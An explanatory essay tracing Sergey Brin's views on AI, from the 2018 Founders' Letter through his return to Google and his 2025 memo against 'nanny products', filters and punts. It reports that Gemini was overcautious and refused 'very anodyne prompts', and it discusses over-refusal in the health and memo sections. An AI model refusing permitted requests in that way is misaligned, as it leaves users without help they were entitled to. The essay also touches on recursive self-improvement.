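# Sergey Brin on AI: from the 2018 Founders' Letter to the race for AGI

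## What did Brin say about AI's dangers before ChatGPT?

Sergey Brin is a Soviet-born American computer scientist who founded Google with Larry Page in 1998, when both were graduate students at Stanford University. Alphabet has been Google's parent company since 2015, and Brin was Alphabet's president until December 2019. Alphabet's *Notice of 2018 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2018) lists him that spring as president, co-founder and a director since 1998, aged 44. His opinions count for more than a president's usually would because Alphabet's Class B shares, the kind the founders hold, carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one and Class C shares none.

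Brin returned to hands-on AI work in 2023, some months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. STVP (2025), the entrepreneurship programme at Stanford's engineering school, describes him as an active board member who has been involved in Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists him as a candidate for re-election to the board.

In 2018 Alphabet had two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google Brain began around 2011 inside Google X, the division for long-shot projects that Brin ran. It worked on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Speakers, including Brin, draw that line in different places. Google merged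 the two in 2023 as Google DeepMind.

### The ambition came first

In an interview that The Japan Times (2016) dates to 2004, Brin compared the ultimate search engine to HAL 9000, the computer that kills a spaceship's crew in the film *2001*. He said Google was striving for something like HAL and had come part of the way. He hoped only that "it would never have a bug like HAL did". The remark was a joke and is weak evidence of his views, but he treated the machine as the goal and the killing as a defect in it.

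Ten years later he gave a more serious version. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and former head of Sun Microsystems, interviewed Page and Brin in front of an audience of company founders, and the video went up on YouTube at the start of July 2014 (Lorenzetti, 2014, *Google's Larry Page*). When Khosla asked how far machine learning had come, Brin divided Google's work in two (transcript in Khosla, Page and Brin, *Fireside Chat with Google Co-Founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page*). The Brain project took in data such as images and was already helping the self-driving cars and several Google services. DeepMind was working toward "more general intelligence", and he hoped it would one day produce a "fully reasoning AI".

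Brin said one should presume that people will someday make machines "that can reason, think and do things better than we can". He reasoned that human beings are intelligent objects, so intelligent objects can exist. He would not say when such machines would arrive, because computer scientists had promised them for decades and delivered nothing, and he thought a forecast would be foolish. His argument that they are possible is hard to fault, but it doesn't show when they might arrive or whether they would be good to live with.

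When the conversation turned to jobs, Khosla found it "a little bit scary" that machines might take over more than half of them. Page was also worried, because he thought society could meet everyone's basic needs with very little labour but had no plan for people with nothing to do. He suggested a shorter working week. Brin objected mildly that, in the near term, the demand for labour would move from one place to another, since people always want more goods or more entertainment. Brin had just predicted machines that out-think people, but he was the least troubled of the three about the consequences and did not ask who would control such machines.

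### "Sitting right there"

Brin's next long statement came at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of politicians and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland, where Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, interviewed him on stage. The Forum's programme entry, *An Insight, An Idea with Sergey Brin* (2017), dates the session to 19 January 2017.

Brin opened by telling the audience to doubt his answers, because he had not foreseen AI's success. Google Brain had been one of his projects at Google X, but he said, "I didn't pay attention to it at all, to be perfectly honest" (World Economic Forum, *Google co-founder Sergey Brin*, 2017). He had trained as a computer scientist in the 1990s, when the accepted view was that AI did not work, since people had tried neural nets and got nowhere. *An Insight, An Idea with Sergey Brin* (Kuo, 2017) recounts his story that in 2011 Jeff Dean, one of the laboratory's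 lead researchers, told him the computer had made a picture of a cat, and Brin brushed him off. The success of the new networks surprised him "even though I was sitting right there". By 2017, he said, the laboratory's work touched nearly every main Google product, from search to photos to advertising.

This story is a little too neat. In 2014 Brin was already telling Khosla what the Brain project did for the cars, so his years of inattention must have ended before then. But the story does show that Brin missed the change, though he was among the people best placed in the world to see it coming, and that he drew a lesson from this. He told Schwab that nobody knew the limits of the technology and that accurate forecasts were impossible.

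Schwab also asked Brin directly about AI's risks. According to a machine-made transcript of the session, *Sergey Brin* (2018), whose wording may not be exact, Brin said the matter needed thought, and then that he felt like "the Luddite in the room". He meant that he knew the engineering and kept wanting to say that these things were hard to do with a computer, not that he opposed the machines. Everyone else at Davos was taking automation for granted and asking what would become of the workers, and he thought they were right to look ahead. He saw AI as a continuation of two centuries of automation, and thought people could channel it but not stop it.

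The harms Brin discussed then were social. He hoped that people whose dull tasks disappeared would find more creative work, and he wanted them to have the education and money to make the change, because he thought nobody should have to study Shakespeare hungry. When Schwab complained that regulators took five years to act, Brin replied that government and business were too often antagonists and ought to work together. When Schwab imagined software so good at predicting votes that elections became unnecessary, Brin did not sound alarmed. He took the idea further by asking why have elected leaders at all, and remarked that people's values might have changed beyond recognition in a hundred years.

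### The letter of April 2018

Google's founders write to shareholders every year. Page had been signing the letters, but Brin signed the one published on 27 April 2018, his first since 2014, according to Reuters' *Alphabet's Sergey Brin says company must assume greater responsibility*. The letter is about 1,060 words long and is titled Alphabet's *2017 Founders' Letter* because it covers 2017.

Brin began the letter with the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, "the best of times" and "the worst of times", and took two of his four headings from it. His first subject was computing power. The Pentium II processors that Google used in its first year did about 100 million floating point operations (basic sums on decimal numbers) per second. The graphics processors, or GPUs, that it used in 2018 did about 20 trillion, some 200,000 times as many. Google's own TPUs, chips that it designed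 for machine learning, reached 180 trillion, or 1.8 million times the Pentium figure. Quantum computers might be far faster still for certain specialised problems. A machine with 333 error-corrected qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, would be faster by a factor of a googol, the number after which Google is named, which is a one followed by a hundred zeros.

Brin gave three causes for the boom. The first was Moore's Law, the steady shrinking of transistors, though it had slowed by some measures. The second was demand from computer games and cryptocurrency mining. The third, which he considered the most important, was machine learning itself. Fast chips had made it possible, and it now gave companies their main reason to build faster ones.

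Then he turned to AI, which he called "the most significant development in computing in my lifetime". Neural networks had been largely forgotten when Google started. Now they recognised objects for Waymo's self-driving cars, translated over 100 languages, captioned a billion YouTube videos, cut waste in data centres, suggested short replies to emails, helped doctors diagnose a diabetic eye disease, and found new planetary systems. The last of his eleven examples was AutoML, software that designs better neural networks, which he presented as another useful application. AutoML is an early, narrow case of what people now call recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI.

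Brin followed the list with five questions about these tools: how will they affect employment, how can we understand what they are doing "under the hood", what about fairness, how might they manipulate people, and "Are they safe?" He did not answer them, but wrote that serious thought and research were going into all five. Safety, he wrote, covered everything from "the fears of sci-fi style sentience" to nearer matters such as checking how well self-driving cars perform. Of the five topics, only employment had taken up much of his time at Davos fifteen months earlier.

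He backed this with links to four existing initiatives. Pulse's *Silicon Valley has outgrown the time of being 'wide-eyed and idealistic'*, a repost of a Business Insider story, names them. "Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion" was a 2016 Google post on practical ways machine-learning systems can go wrong. DeepMind Ethics & Society was a research unit, PAIR was a Google project on how people and AI work together, and the Partnership on AI was a body that several technology companies had set up jointly. None of the four limited what Alphabet would build.

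At the end of the AI passage, Brin wrote that he expected machine learning to keep evolving rapidly and Alphabet to keep leading "in both the technological and ethical evolution of the field". The letter then covers Alphabet's businesses, briefly praising Google Brain and DeepMind as "centers of excellence". In closing, Brin wrote that technology companies had been "wide-eyed and idealistic" and that history had mostly proved them right, but that people across the world were raising legitimate questions. He was optimistic, though he wrote that the path called for "deep responsibility, care, and humility".

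### Was it a warning?

Much of the press read Brin's 2018 Founders' Letter as a warning about AI. IANS's *Artificial Intelligence needs responsible approach* (2018), from an Indian news agency, reported that Brin "has warned" of the need for care. Cuthbertson's *Google founder warns of AI’s ‘sci-fi style sentience’ potential* (2018), in the Independent, went furthest, claiming Brin had said that AI could lead to the doomsday scenarios of science fiction. Brin had only mentioned such fears as one end of a range, and had not said that he shared them.

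CNBC's reporter read the same letter as a showcase for Google's uses of AI. The story, which survives as Public Gaming's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin lays out the many ways the company uses* (2018), covers the products first and the risks afterwards. The letter's proportions support this reading, since about 100 of its 1,060 words raise dangers of AI. Counting the whole closing section, which is about technology in general and is half praise, brings the share to roughly a fifth. Brin did not propose a slowdown, ask for regulation or name any product that Alphabet would hold back, and he expected the company to stay in front.

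The 2018 Founders' Letter is an enthusiast's progress report with one worried paragraph, so headlines that later called it a warning overstate it. Brin still deserves some credit for that paragraph, because nobody obliged him to tell investors that his engineers might not understand their own systems, or that those systems might manipulate people. Business Insider's reporter called the letter a marked change of tone from an executive who had at times dismissed public concerns as "hypothetical situations", and the tone does differ from that of the Davos interview.

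In 2014 Brin told an audience to presume that machines would one day think better than people, and named DeepMind as Google's attempt to build such machines. Oddly, his 2018 letter mentions DeepMind again but not the goal of AGI. His phrase about sentience comes closest, but it is slightly misleading, because a machine without feelings can still do great harm if it is very capable and pursues the wrong goal.

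### What he left out

The letter came at a bad time for large technology companies. Facebook was facing the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of its users' personal data, and in March an Uber self-driving car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Bergen (2018), in *Alphabet's Brin Stresses Humility in Midst of Big Tech Backlash*, called Brin's tone "somber" and placed it in the context of pressure from regulators in Europe and Washington over data collection and market power. Reuters pointed out that Brin did not address Google's dominance in search advertising, its privacy policies or its part in spreading misinformation, and that he specified no action to go with the new responsibilities. On the same day, Alphabet advised shareholders to vote against all seven investor proposals at its annual meeting, including one for equal voting rights and one for a report on how the company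 governed content. The Register's *Google founder Sergey Brin promises to protect humanity from AI* (2018) was ruder, noting that his list of questions left out "Will they serve ads really well?"

The largest omission from Brin's letter on responsibility was a dispute then under way between Google and its employees over what the company's AI should be allowed to do. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. By April more than 3,000 employees had signed a petition asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and to promise that the company would never build warfare technology, and about a dozen of them resigned in May (Fortune, 2018).

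The staff won at first. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June, six weeks after the letter, it issued principles that ruled out many kinds of weapons and surveillance work (Kelleher, 2018). But Google dropped the explicit pledge in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

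About a month after the letter, Brin told employees his own view of the military work. Pressman (2018), citing the New York Times in *Controversial Google Military AI Contract Fuels AI Regulation Debate*, reports that he said the world would be better off if armed forces dealt with Google and not only with traditional defence contractors. Pressman objected that this reasoning "could justify almost any unethical or risky decision", and as a general rule it could, since there is nearly always somebody worse who might do the job. Brin's defenders could answer that sometimes somebody worse really would do it, and that Amazon and Microsoft were competing for the same work. Brin was judging a risky use of AI by who else would do it if Google stayed out.

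## Why did Brin go back to working on AI at Google?

Brin stepped down as Alphabet's president in December 2019, about eighteen months after he defended Google's military work to its staff. Page stepped down as chief executive at the same time, and Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, replaced him. The founders promised "advice and love, but not daily nagging". They kept their board seats and, together, most of Alphabet's votes, so Brin could come back whenever he liked.

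Brin mostly stayed away from Google for three years. *Sergey Brin Is Back in the Trenches at Google* (Kruppa and Seetharaman, 2023), the fullest early account of his return, published in the Wall Street Journal, describes him as an occasional presence at headquarters during that time. He focused mostly on airships, disaster aid and giving away some of his money.

### ChatGPT and the call to the founders

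OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". They thought Google's existing chatbot, LaMDA, could rival ChatGPT, but chatbots posed a problem for Google's business. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and people who get a full answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an ad. One Google executive described the company's response as make or break for its future. Pichai upended the work of many groups, and Google moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release AI products before its developer conference in May.

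Pichai also called the founders. Grant (2023) reports in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* that Page and Brin met with executives several times that December about the rival chatbot. Grant notes that neither man had spent much time at Google since leaving his daily role.

Pichai later denied issuing a "code red". In *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, he said other people at Google had probably sent emails using the phrase. But he confirmed that he had called Page and Brin, had met them a few times and was asking teams to move with urgency.

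Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, just after Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, as Fortune (2023) reported. Bard reached the public in March and got lukewarm reviews. Pichai told Hard Fork that Google had entered a souped-up Civic in a race against more powerful cars. That spring he merged Google Brain with DeepMind under DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis. Hassabis later explained that even Google did not have enough computing power for two attempts at a leading model (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). The merged laboratory built Gemini to compete with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

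### What he did there

By July 2023 Brin was coming to the Mountain View offices three or four days a week. Officially, he was still just a board member and Alphabet's second-largest individual shareholder, after Page, according to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin taking more active AI role at Google* (2023).

Current and former employees and other people familiar with the matter told Kruppa and Seetharaman that Brin sat beside the Gemini researchers and talked with them about "loss curves", which plot how a model's errors fall as it trains. He ran weekly discussions of new AI research. Before the May conference, he and Page sat in on reviews of the AI products that Google planned to show. He also intervened in the hiring of sought-after researchers, where Google needed help because several researchers who had written its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, had left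 to found competing startups. Employees said he had needed to catch up with recent developments and had not contributed significantly to the code.

Two years later, Brin described his own work just as modestly. In May 2025 he told the hosts of All-In, a podcast about technology and business, that the code he submitted "wasn't very exciting" and consisted of small changes he needed to get access and run basic experiments (transcript in The Singju Post (2025)). He had first worked closely with the people doing pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, and ran "little baby experiments" of his own for fun. Later he moved toward post-training, the tuning that follows, because it had become more important once there were models that reason before they answer. In a 2026 interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief, which Lichtenberg wrote up, Hassabis said Brin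 had been "in the weeds, programming". That makes Brin's part sound larger, but Hassabis may have had reason to be generous, since Brin is one of his company's controlling shareholders.

Brin also told All-In that he had no real executive responsibilities. That was true on paper, but he still had more influence over staff than an ordinary engineer usually has. In the same interview, he described giving an AI tool the contents of a Gemini team's work chat and having it assign everyone something to do. He pasted the assignments back into the chat without at first saying where they came from. Then he asked the tool who deserved promotion, and it picked a quiet young engineer he had not noticed. He raised this with her manager, who agreed that she had been working hard, and Brin thought the promotion had gone through.

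### The reasons he gave

The earliest account of Brin's motives is second-hand. In March 2023 Pichai told the Hard Fork podcast that Brin had been "hanging out with our engineers for a while now" and would call the technology the most exciting thing he had seen in his lifetime.

Brin gave his own explanation that August at a hackathon in the AGI House, a mansion south of San Francisco. One of the roughly 200 startup founders, investors and researchers there asked why he had gone back. He said he had more or less retired around the start of the pandemic, had never seen a time in computer science "as revolutionary as this", and "didn't want to miss out". Heath reported the answer in *Why Google’s co-founder left retirement to work on AI*, using an attendee's recording. Of Brin's own statements, this is the best evidence of why he returned, because he was speaking off the cuff within months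 of going back.

On All-In in May 2025, Brin added that he had run into "this guy named Dan", who worked at OpenAI, at a small party. Dan asked him what he was doing, given that this was the greatest moment of change in the history of computer science. Brin thought Dan was right. He said he had already started going into the office a little by then, so Dan can't be the reason he first went back, though he may be a reason Brin took it seriously. Brin didn't say when the party took place.

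That same month, Brin walked unannounced onto the stage at I/O, Google's developer conference, where the journalist Alex Kantrowitz was interviewing Hassabis. Kantrowitz suggested that the companies were in a race and asked Brin whether that was why he had come back. Brin answered that "anybody who's a computer scientist should not be retired right now" and that AI was scientifically far more exciting than the early web or mobile phones. "I wouldn't say it's because of the race," he said, but added that Google fully intended Gemini to be the first AGI (The Singju Post).

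At Stanford in December 2025, Brin gave a more personal reason. Asked by a student what makes a good life, he called his retirement "the worst decision". He had planned to sit in cafés and study physics, but a month later the pandemic closed the cafés. He said he was stewing, "spiraling" and losing his sharpness. When a few employees began returning to the closed offices, he went in too, occasionally at first, and then spent more and more time on what became Gemini (Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025)).

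Accounts differ on when Brin returned. Lichtenberg says he came back when the offices reopened in 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*, gives Brin's own account, which is that he began visiting only months after the pandemic started, when few people were allowed in. Brin's account is more likely, since the Wall Street Journal's sources also remembered him dropping in before ChatGPT was released.

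### Would he have come back without ChatGPT?

Brin's unhappiness in 2020 doesn't explain why his visits to Google turned into a job in 2023. If boredom had brought him back, he should have returned as soon as there was an office to return to, whatever OpenAI was doing, and he could have worked on almost anything. He did start visiting early, but he was still an occasional visitor in 2022.

Excitement about the science doesn't easily explain the timing either. In his 2018 letter Brin had already called AI the most significant development in computing in his lifetime, yet twenty months later he retired to study physics. So something must have changed after 2019. It may have been the technology, which had improved a great deal, as ChatGPT made obvious. Even a computer scientist with no financial stake might well have wanted to come out of retirement in December 2022.

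But Brin hardly needed OpenAI to show him what a language model could do. Pichai told Hard Fork that he had been talking to LaMDA at home with his son perhaps two years earlier, and Brin, as a co-founder on the board, could presumably have tried it whenever he asked. The new development in November 2022 was that a competitor had released such a program to the public, and the public loved it. Brin may not have been following LaMDA, just as he had once ignored Google Brain, and may have learned what these models could do from ChatGPT. If so, he discovered the technical progress and the competition at the same time, and the timing of his return can't show which one brought him back.

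Competition is the explanation that best fits the dates. Brin became more involved after Pichai's call and the December meetings about ChatGPT. Reuters later reported that ChatGPT's launch "jolted" Google and that Brin worked to motivate the staff afterwards, as he was doing again in 2026 (Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*).

The work Brin chose gives less evidence of his motive than it seems to. Gemini was Google's most urgent commercial project and also the obvious place for a computer scientist to have fun, so working on it fits either motive, as does studying loss curves. His product reviews before a launch and fights over hiring look more like the work of a worried owner. The baby experiments look like the work of an enthusiast, because Google did not need them.

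Brin also had a financial reason to return. His stake in Alphabet was worth close to $90 billion in July 2023, so a 10% fall in the share price would have cost him about $9 billion on paper. He joked at the hackathon that he didn't need the income and wasn't paid anyway. That is surely true, but a founder can want his company to survive even if he doesn't need the money. The main weakness of the financial explanation is that he had held an enormous stake throughout his retirement. The stake gave him a reason to respond to a threat, but Google had not faced one of that size until ChatGPT.

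Competitive pressure alone doesn't seem to explain Brin's return, because Larry Page faced the same pressure and is not reported to have joined the researchers. Page owned even more of Alphabet than Brin did, got the same call from Pichai and went to the same meetings in December 2022. In the 2026 Fortune interview, Hassabis described Page's role as more strategic. The difference must come from the two men. Brin's own reasons were that he liked the technical work and had been miserable without it.

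So Brin was probably already coming back for personal reasons before ChatGPT, and the threat it posed to Google led him to work there regularly. Without ChatGPT, he might have continued to visit only occasionally. Employees who spoke to the Wall Street Journal in 2023 also cited both his long interest in AI and Google's slowness in turning its research into products.

This account gives competition a larger role than Brin did at I/O, but there are good reasons to trust the dates more than his explanations. He gave most of those explanations two or three years later, when Gemini was doing well and he was enjoying himself, and people tend to remember their motives in light of how things turned out. The settings also influenced what he said. A student's question about the good life invites an answer about cafés and loneliness, and it would have been strange for a founder to say "yes, we were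 losing" on Google's own stage. Pichai's memory has the same slant. In City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, he recalls that he "was excited" when ChatGPT launched, which may be true, but he was also pulling people off other work to respond to it.

In February 2025, three months before I/O, Brin wrote to the people working on Gemini that competition had "accelerated immensely" and that "the final race to AGI is afoot" (Fortune). That message makes "I wouldn't say it's because of the race" hard to take at face value. It doesn't prove why he went back in 2022, though, since people often stay in a job for different reasons from the ones that made them take it.

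When Brin explained his return at the hackathon, on All-In, at I/O and at Stanford, he did not say that he wanted to make AI safer, or that a careful company ought to get to AGI before a careless one. He had used an argument very like the second in 2018 to defend working with the Pentagon. At I/O, Kantrowitz asked Brin and Hassabis whether one company would reach AGI and end the contest. Brin expected somebody to get there first and others to follow, since the companies were constantly leapfrogging one another. Hassabis, answering next, said that the first such systems had to be built "reliably and safely".

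## What did Brin think was wrong with Google's caution?

In March 2024 Brin said publicly that Google had released an AI product without testing it enough. By February 2025 he was telling the Gemini team that its products had too many filters. The two views are consistent, because safeguards also need testing, and a badly tested safeguard was a large part of what went wrong with Gemini's image generator.

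### The image generator

At the start of February 2024, Google enabled its Gemini chatbot to generate images, including images of people. Users soon found that it got the race of historical figures wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*, reports that it drew racially diverse Nazis, and that users complained of non-white versions of Adolf Hitler, the pope and medieval Vikings. The backlash came largely from the political right. Investors wiped $90 billion off Alphabet's value, the technology blogger Ben Thompson called for Pichai to resign, and Pichai told staff that the images were "completely unacceptable".

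Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, gave the company's explanation on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people in response to open requests, such as football players or someone walking a dog, but had not made exceptions for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing some "very anodyne prompts" altogether. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature came back.

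On 2 March (The Guardian, *‘We Definitely Messed Up’*, 2024), Brin answered questions at a hackathon in the AGI House. "We definitely messed up on the image generation," he said, mostly because of a lack of thorough testing (transcript in Ben's Bites' *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI*). He thought people had good reason to be upset. He also said that Google had not fully understood why its text model leaned left in many cases, that nobody had intended this, and that any company's model would give strange answers if people pushed it hard enough.

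Poor testing explains how the feature reached the public, since a few requests for historical scenes would have exposed the fault, but it doesn't explain as well why the errors were all of the same kind. Google seems to have worked hard to avoid the embarrassment of a machine that draws only white people, and to have thought very little about the opposite problem.

### "Too timid"

Six months later, Brin was complaining about slowness. He made an unscheduled appearance at the All-In podcast's conference in September 2024, where David Friedberg, one of the hosts, asked him about a rumor. Google's engineers had supposedly shown Brin that AI could write code but were keeping the ability out of Gemini in case it made mistakes, and Brin had told them to release it. Brin said he didn't remember the specifics but wasn't surprised (transcript in All-In Summit's *In conversation with Sergey Brin*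 (2024)). The story is therefore hearsay, but he readily defended the attitude behind it.

Brin thought Google had become a little fearful as it grew and had more to lose. It had invented the transformer but was then "too timid to deploy" the language models that came out of it. He granted that it had good reasons, since the models made mistakes, gave embarrassing answers and were sometimes very dumb. But they also let people do things they could never have done before, such as writing the complicated programs he had been working on with his children. So he thought companies had to accept some embarrassment and risk rather than keep the technology hidden until it was perfect. Google should tell people that it was amazing but would now and then get something badly wrong, and then let them experiment.

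At Stanford in December 2025, Brin was blunter and also criticized Google for underinvesting. He said it "for sure messed up" after publishing the transformer paper in 2017 by not taking the work seriously enough or putting enough computing power behind it. He also said Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Stanford eCorner). OpenAI pursued the idea with the help of people who had left Google, which Brin called a "super smart insight".

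Brin treated these two failures as one, but only Google's fear of its chatbot was caution. Google would not have been scared of a technology it thought unimportant, but not buying the chips suggests it thought AI didn't matter, or at least not yet. More courage would have fixed only the first problem. The second looks more like the inattention Brin confessed to at Davos in 2017. He also left out the threat to Google's advertising, which is a different worry from the fear of looking silly. When someone at the AGI House asked him about it, Brin said that "of all people" he was not too concerned about shifts in the business model, because anything valuable enough could be made to pay for itself. That may be true of him, but it's a poor guide to what his executives were thinking while the language models went unreleased.

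Brin drew a seemingly opposite lesson from his own worst product failure, Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles. He had launched it a decade earlier with a stunt involving skydivers and airships. He told the Stanford students that he had "jumped the gun", and that they should fully develop an idea before showing it off, because public expectations and costs then start to grow and force a deadline. The two lessons are loosely compatible. At the AGI House he had said his mistake with Glass was to push it as a finished product when it was more of a prototype. His rule for language models was to release them early and tell everyone that they were unfinished.

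It's a sensible rule for a program that makes a mess of a Sudoku puzzle, because the user sees the mistake and tries again. When Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, asked whether we were ready for the speed of AI's progress, Brin gave much the same reason for staying calm: AIs were still dumb often enough that people were always supervising them. But his job was to make the models better, which weakens that safeguard.

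### The memo of 26 February 2025

Brin set out his complaints most fully in a memo to hundreds of employees working on Gemini in Google DeepMind, Hassabis's division. Li (2025), in *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*, says it went out on a Wednesday, which was 26 February. The New York Times reported the memo first, and The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* then printed it in full.

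Brin opens the memo with praise for two years of work on Gemini, followed by the line about the "final race to AGI". He thought Google had everything it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He then makes nine short points, each with its own heading.

Brin wrote that AGI "will happen with takeoff, when the AI improves itself". This is full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one and people contribute less each round. "Takeoff" is when the process starts to speed up. Brin expected people to help a great deal at the beginning, so he thought what mattered most for now was how well Gemini wrote code, especially when working on Google's own. He wanted the staff to become the most efficient programmers and AI scientists in the world by using their own AI.

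His advice on working hours got most of the headlines. He said about 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity", citing only his own experience. He thought people who worked much more could burn out or lose their creativity. Some worked less, he said, and a small number "put in the bare minimum to get by", which he called unproductive and highly demoralising to everyone else. He also recommended being in the office at least every weekday, next to the people working on the same thing, because he thought talking in person was far more effective than video calls. He wanted fewer reporting lines that crossed countries, cities or even buildings, and clearer responsibility within each group.

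Ma (2025) notes in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week* that Google's official policy remained at least three days a week in the office. Still, Brin's voting power makes his recommendation hard to treat as one colleague's opinion, and an engineer hoping for promotion would be taking a risk by ignoring it.

Much of the rest of the memo is practical engineering advice. Brin wants Google to use simple methods where they work, so it shouldn't train a separate model when a well-written instruction gets the right behaviour out of an existing one. Ideally, Google would have one recipe and one model for everything. He wants every test, data source and dashboard to work, and he wants tools fast enough that nobody has to wait 20 minutes to run a bit of Python on Google's computing clusters. He also wants people to try many ideas in small experiments and scale up the ones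 whose advantage grows, because he thinks people who work only on the largest models drift into making minor tweaks and fitting the model to its tests. Here he is asking for more rigour, which a reader who knew the memo only from the headlines would not expect.

Brin's final point is headed "No punting", where a punt is an answer that avoids the request. He wrote that "we can't keep building nanny products", that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds", and that the company needed capable products and should trust its users.

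### Which caution did he mean?

"Caution" at an AI company can mean at least three things: refusing harmless requests, holding a product back or adding too many disclaimers for fear of embarrassment, and guarding against severe harm. Examples of severe harm include a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or working against the people in charge of it.

In his memo, Brin attacks the refusals directly. He attacks the fear of embarrassment there only by implication, since that fear is why many of the filters exist, but he attacks it openly in his remarks at the All-In conference and at Stanford. The memo does not address severe harm. None of its nine points is about safety, and the words "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear.

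Brin didn't tell staff to drop their protections against catastrophe, and he named no particular filter that he wanted to remove. But he didn't exempt any either, though he could have done so in one more sentence, and "filters of various kinds" is a loose phrase to send to hundreds of engineers under pressure to hurry. A filter that blocks pictures of a white family and one that blocks instructions for growing anthrax can look much the same to the engineers working on them, because both slow the work somewhat and occasionally annoy an innocent user.

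Over-refusal is still a real fault, and Google had acknowledged it a year earlier, when Raghavan admitted that Gemini was turning down innocuous requests. When a chatbot avoids a health question, it does the most harm to people who have nobody else to ask, and they are easy to overlook. Brin pointed out at Stanford that most people don't have experts in every subject around them, and that an AI can give a non-expert a decent overview of chip design or a health question.

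Brin had been more careful about this himself. At the AGI House in March 2024, he said Google was not prepared to let its AIs answer just any medical question directly, because they could make mistakes, and he imagined a doctor between the AI and the patient. The models improved a good deal over the next year and a half, which is a fair reason to be less cautious. But this suggests that the right number of filters depends on how good the model is, and "trust our users" doesn't help determine that number.

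### The case against the memo

Most critics objected to the hours. *Google co-founder says 60-hour workweek the ‘sweet spot’ for productivity* quotes Catherine Eadie, who teaches about mental health at work, calling such a week "burnout waiting to happen". Brin had placed the danger slightly higher, above 60 hours, and neither offered data. Some Google employees told The Verge they found it ironic to hear about 12-hour days from a founder who had retired with Page in 2019 and arguably left the company without direction just before the AI boom.

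Wilkins, in *Google Cofounder Exhorts Employees to Work 60-Hour Weeks to Create AI*, added that Google had laid off more than 13,000 people in recent years and was now asking the rest to work harder on technology meant to replace them. Gizmodo's *Google's Sergey Brin says engineers should work 60-hour weeks in office* compared Brin to a manager who asks a senior employee to train a cheaper successor. It also included the reply from AI's supporters that companies would build more products and need more engineers. The objection about replacement is stronger than the usual complaint about automation because Brin had explicitly said he wanted the AI to take over the work of improving itself. Wilkins also wrote that progress in AI was slowing down, a claim that has not held up.

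The most important objection for safety came from The Verge, which found it "telling" that Brin, who had attended President Trump's inauguration the month before, was using his power seemingly to push for removing Gemini's guardrails. The memo specifies too little to confirm that he wanted this.

People who worried about haste soon had firmer evidence. About a month after the memo, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without the usual report on its safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. On 16 April, Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) and promised fuller reports later. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card's information on safety testing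 "meager", while Google said that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Fortune). A longer report appeared in late June, but the delay was still drawing complaints in August, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

Competition was enough to produce this behaviour at both Google and Meta. Meta got no memo from Brin, yet it published a similarly thin document for its Llama 4 model that spring. The timing of Google's report is consistent with the memo having influenced it, but there is no public evidence that Brin had any say in when the report came out.

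### Google's safety commitments that month

On 4 February 2025, three weeks before the memo, Google made one announcement that loosened the limits on its AI and another that tightened them, at least on paper.

Google loosened its rules by rewriting the AI Principles it had adopted in 2018 after the revolt over Project Maven. Under the old version, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, the company would not build technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance that violates international norms. The new version has no such list. Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika, instead sets out three general tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Google would now judge each piece of work by whether its benefits "substantially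 outweigh potential risks".

Hassabis and Manyika cited as background a "global competition" for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that vague language had replaced a commitment, and Senator Markey's office made the same complaint in a letter. They were right about the wording, because the public can see when a company breaks a ban, but a company that weighs benefits against risks in private can nearly always find that the benefits were larger.

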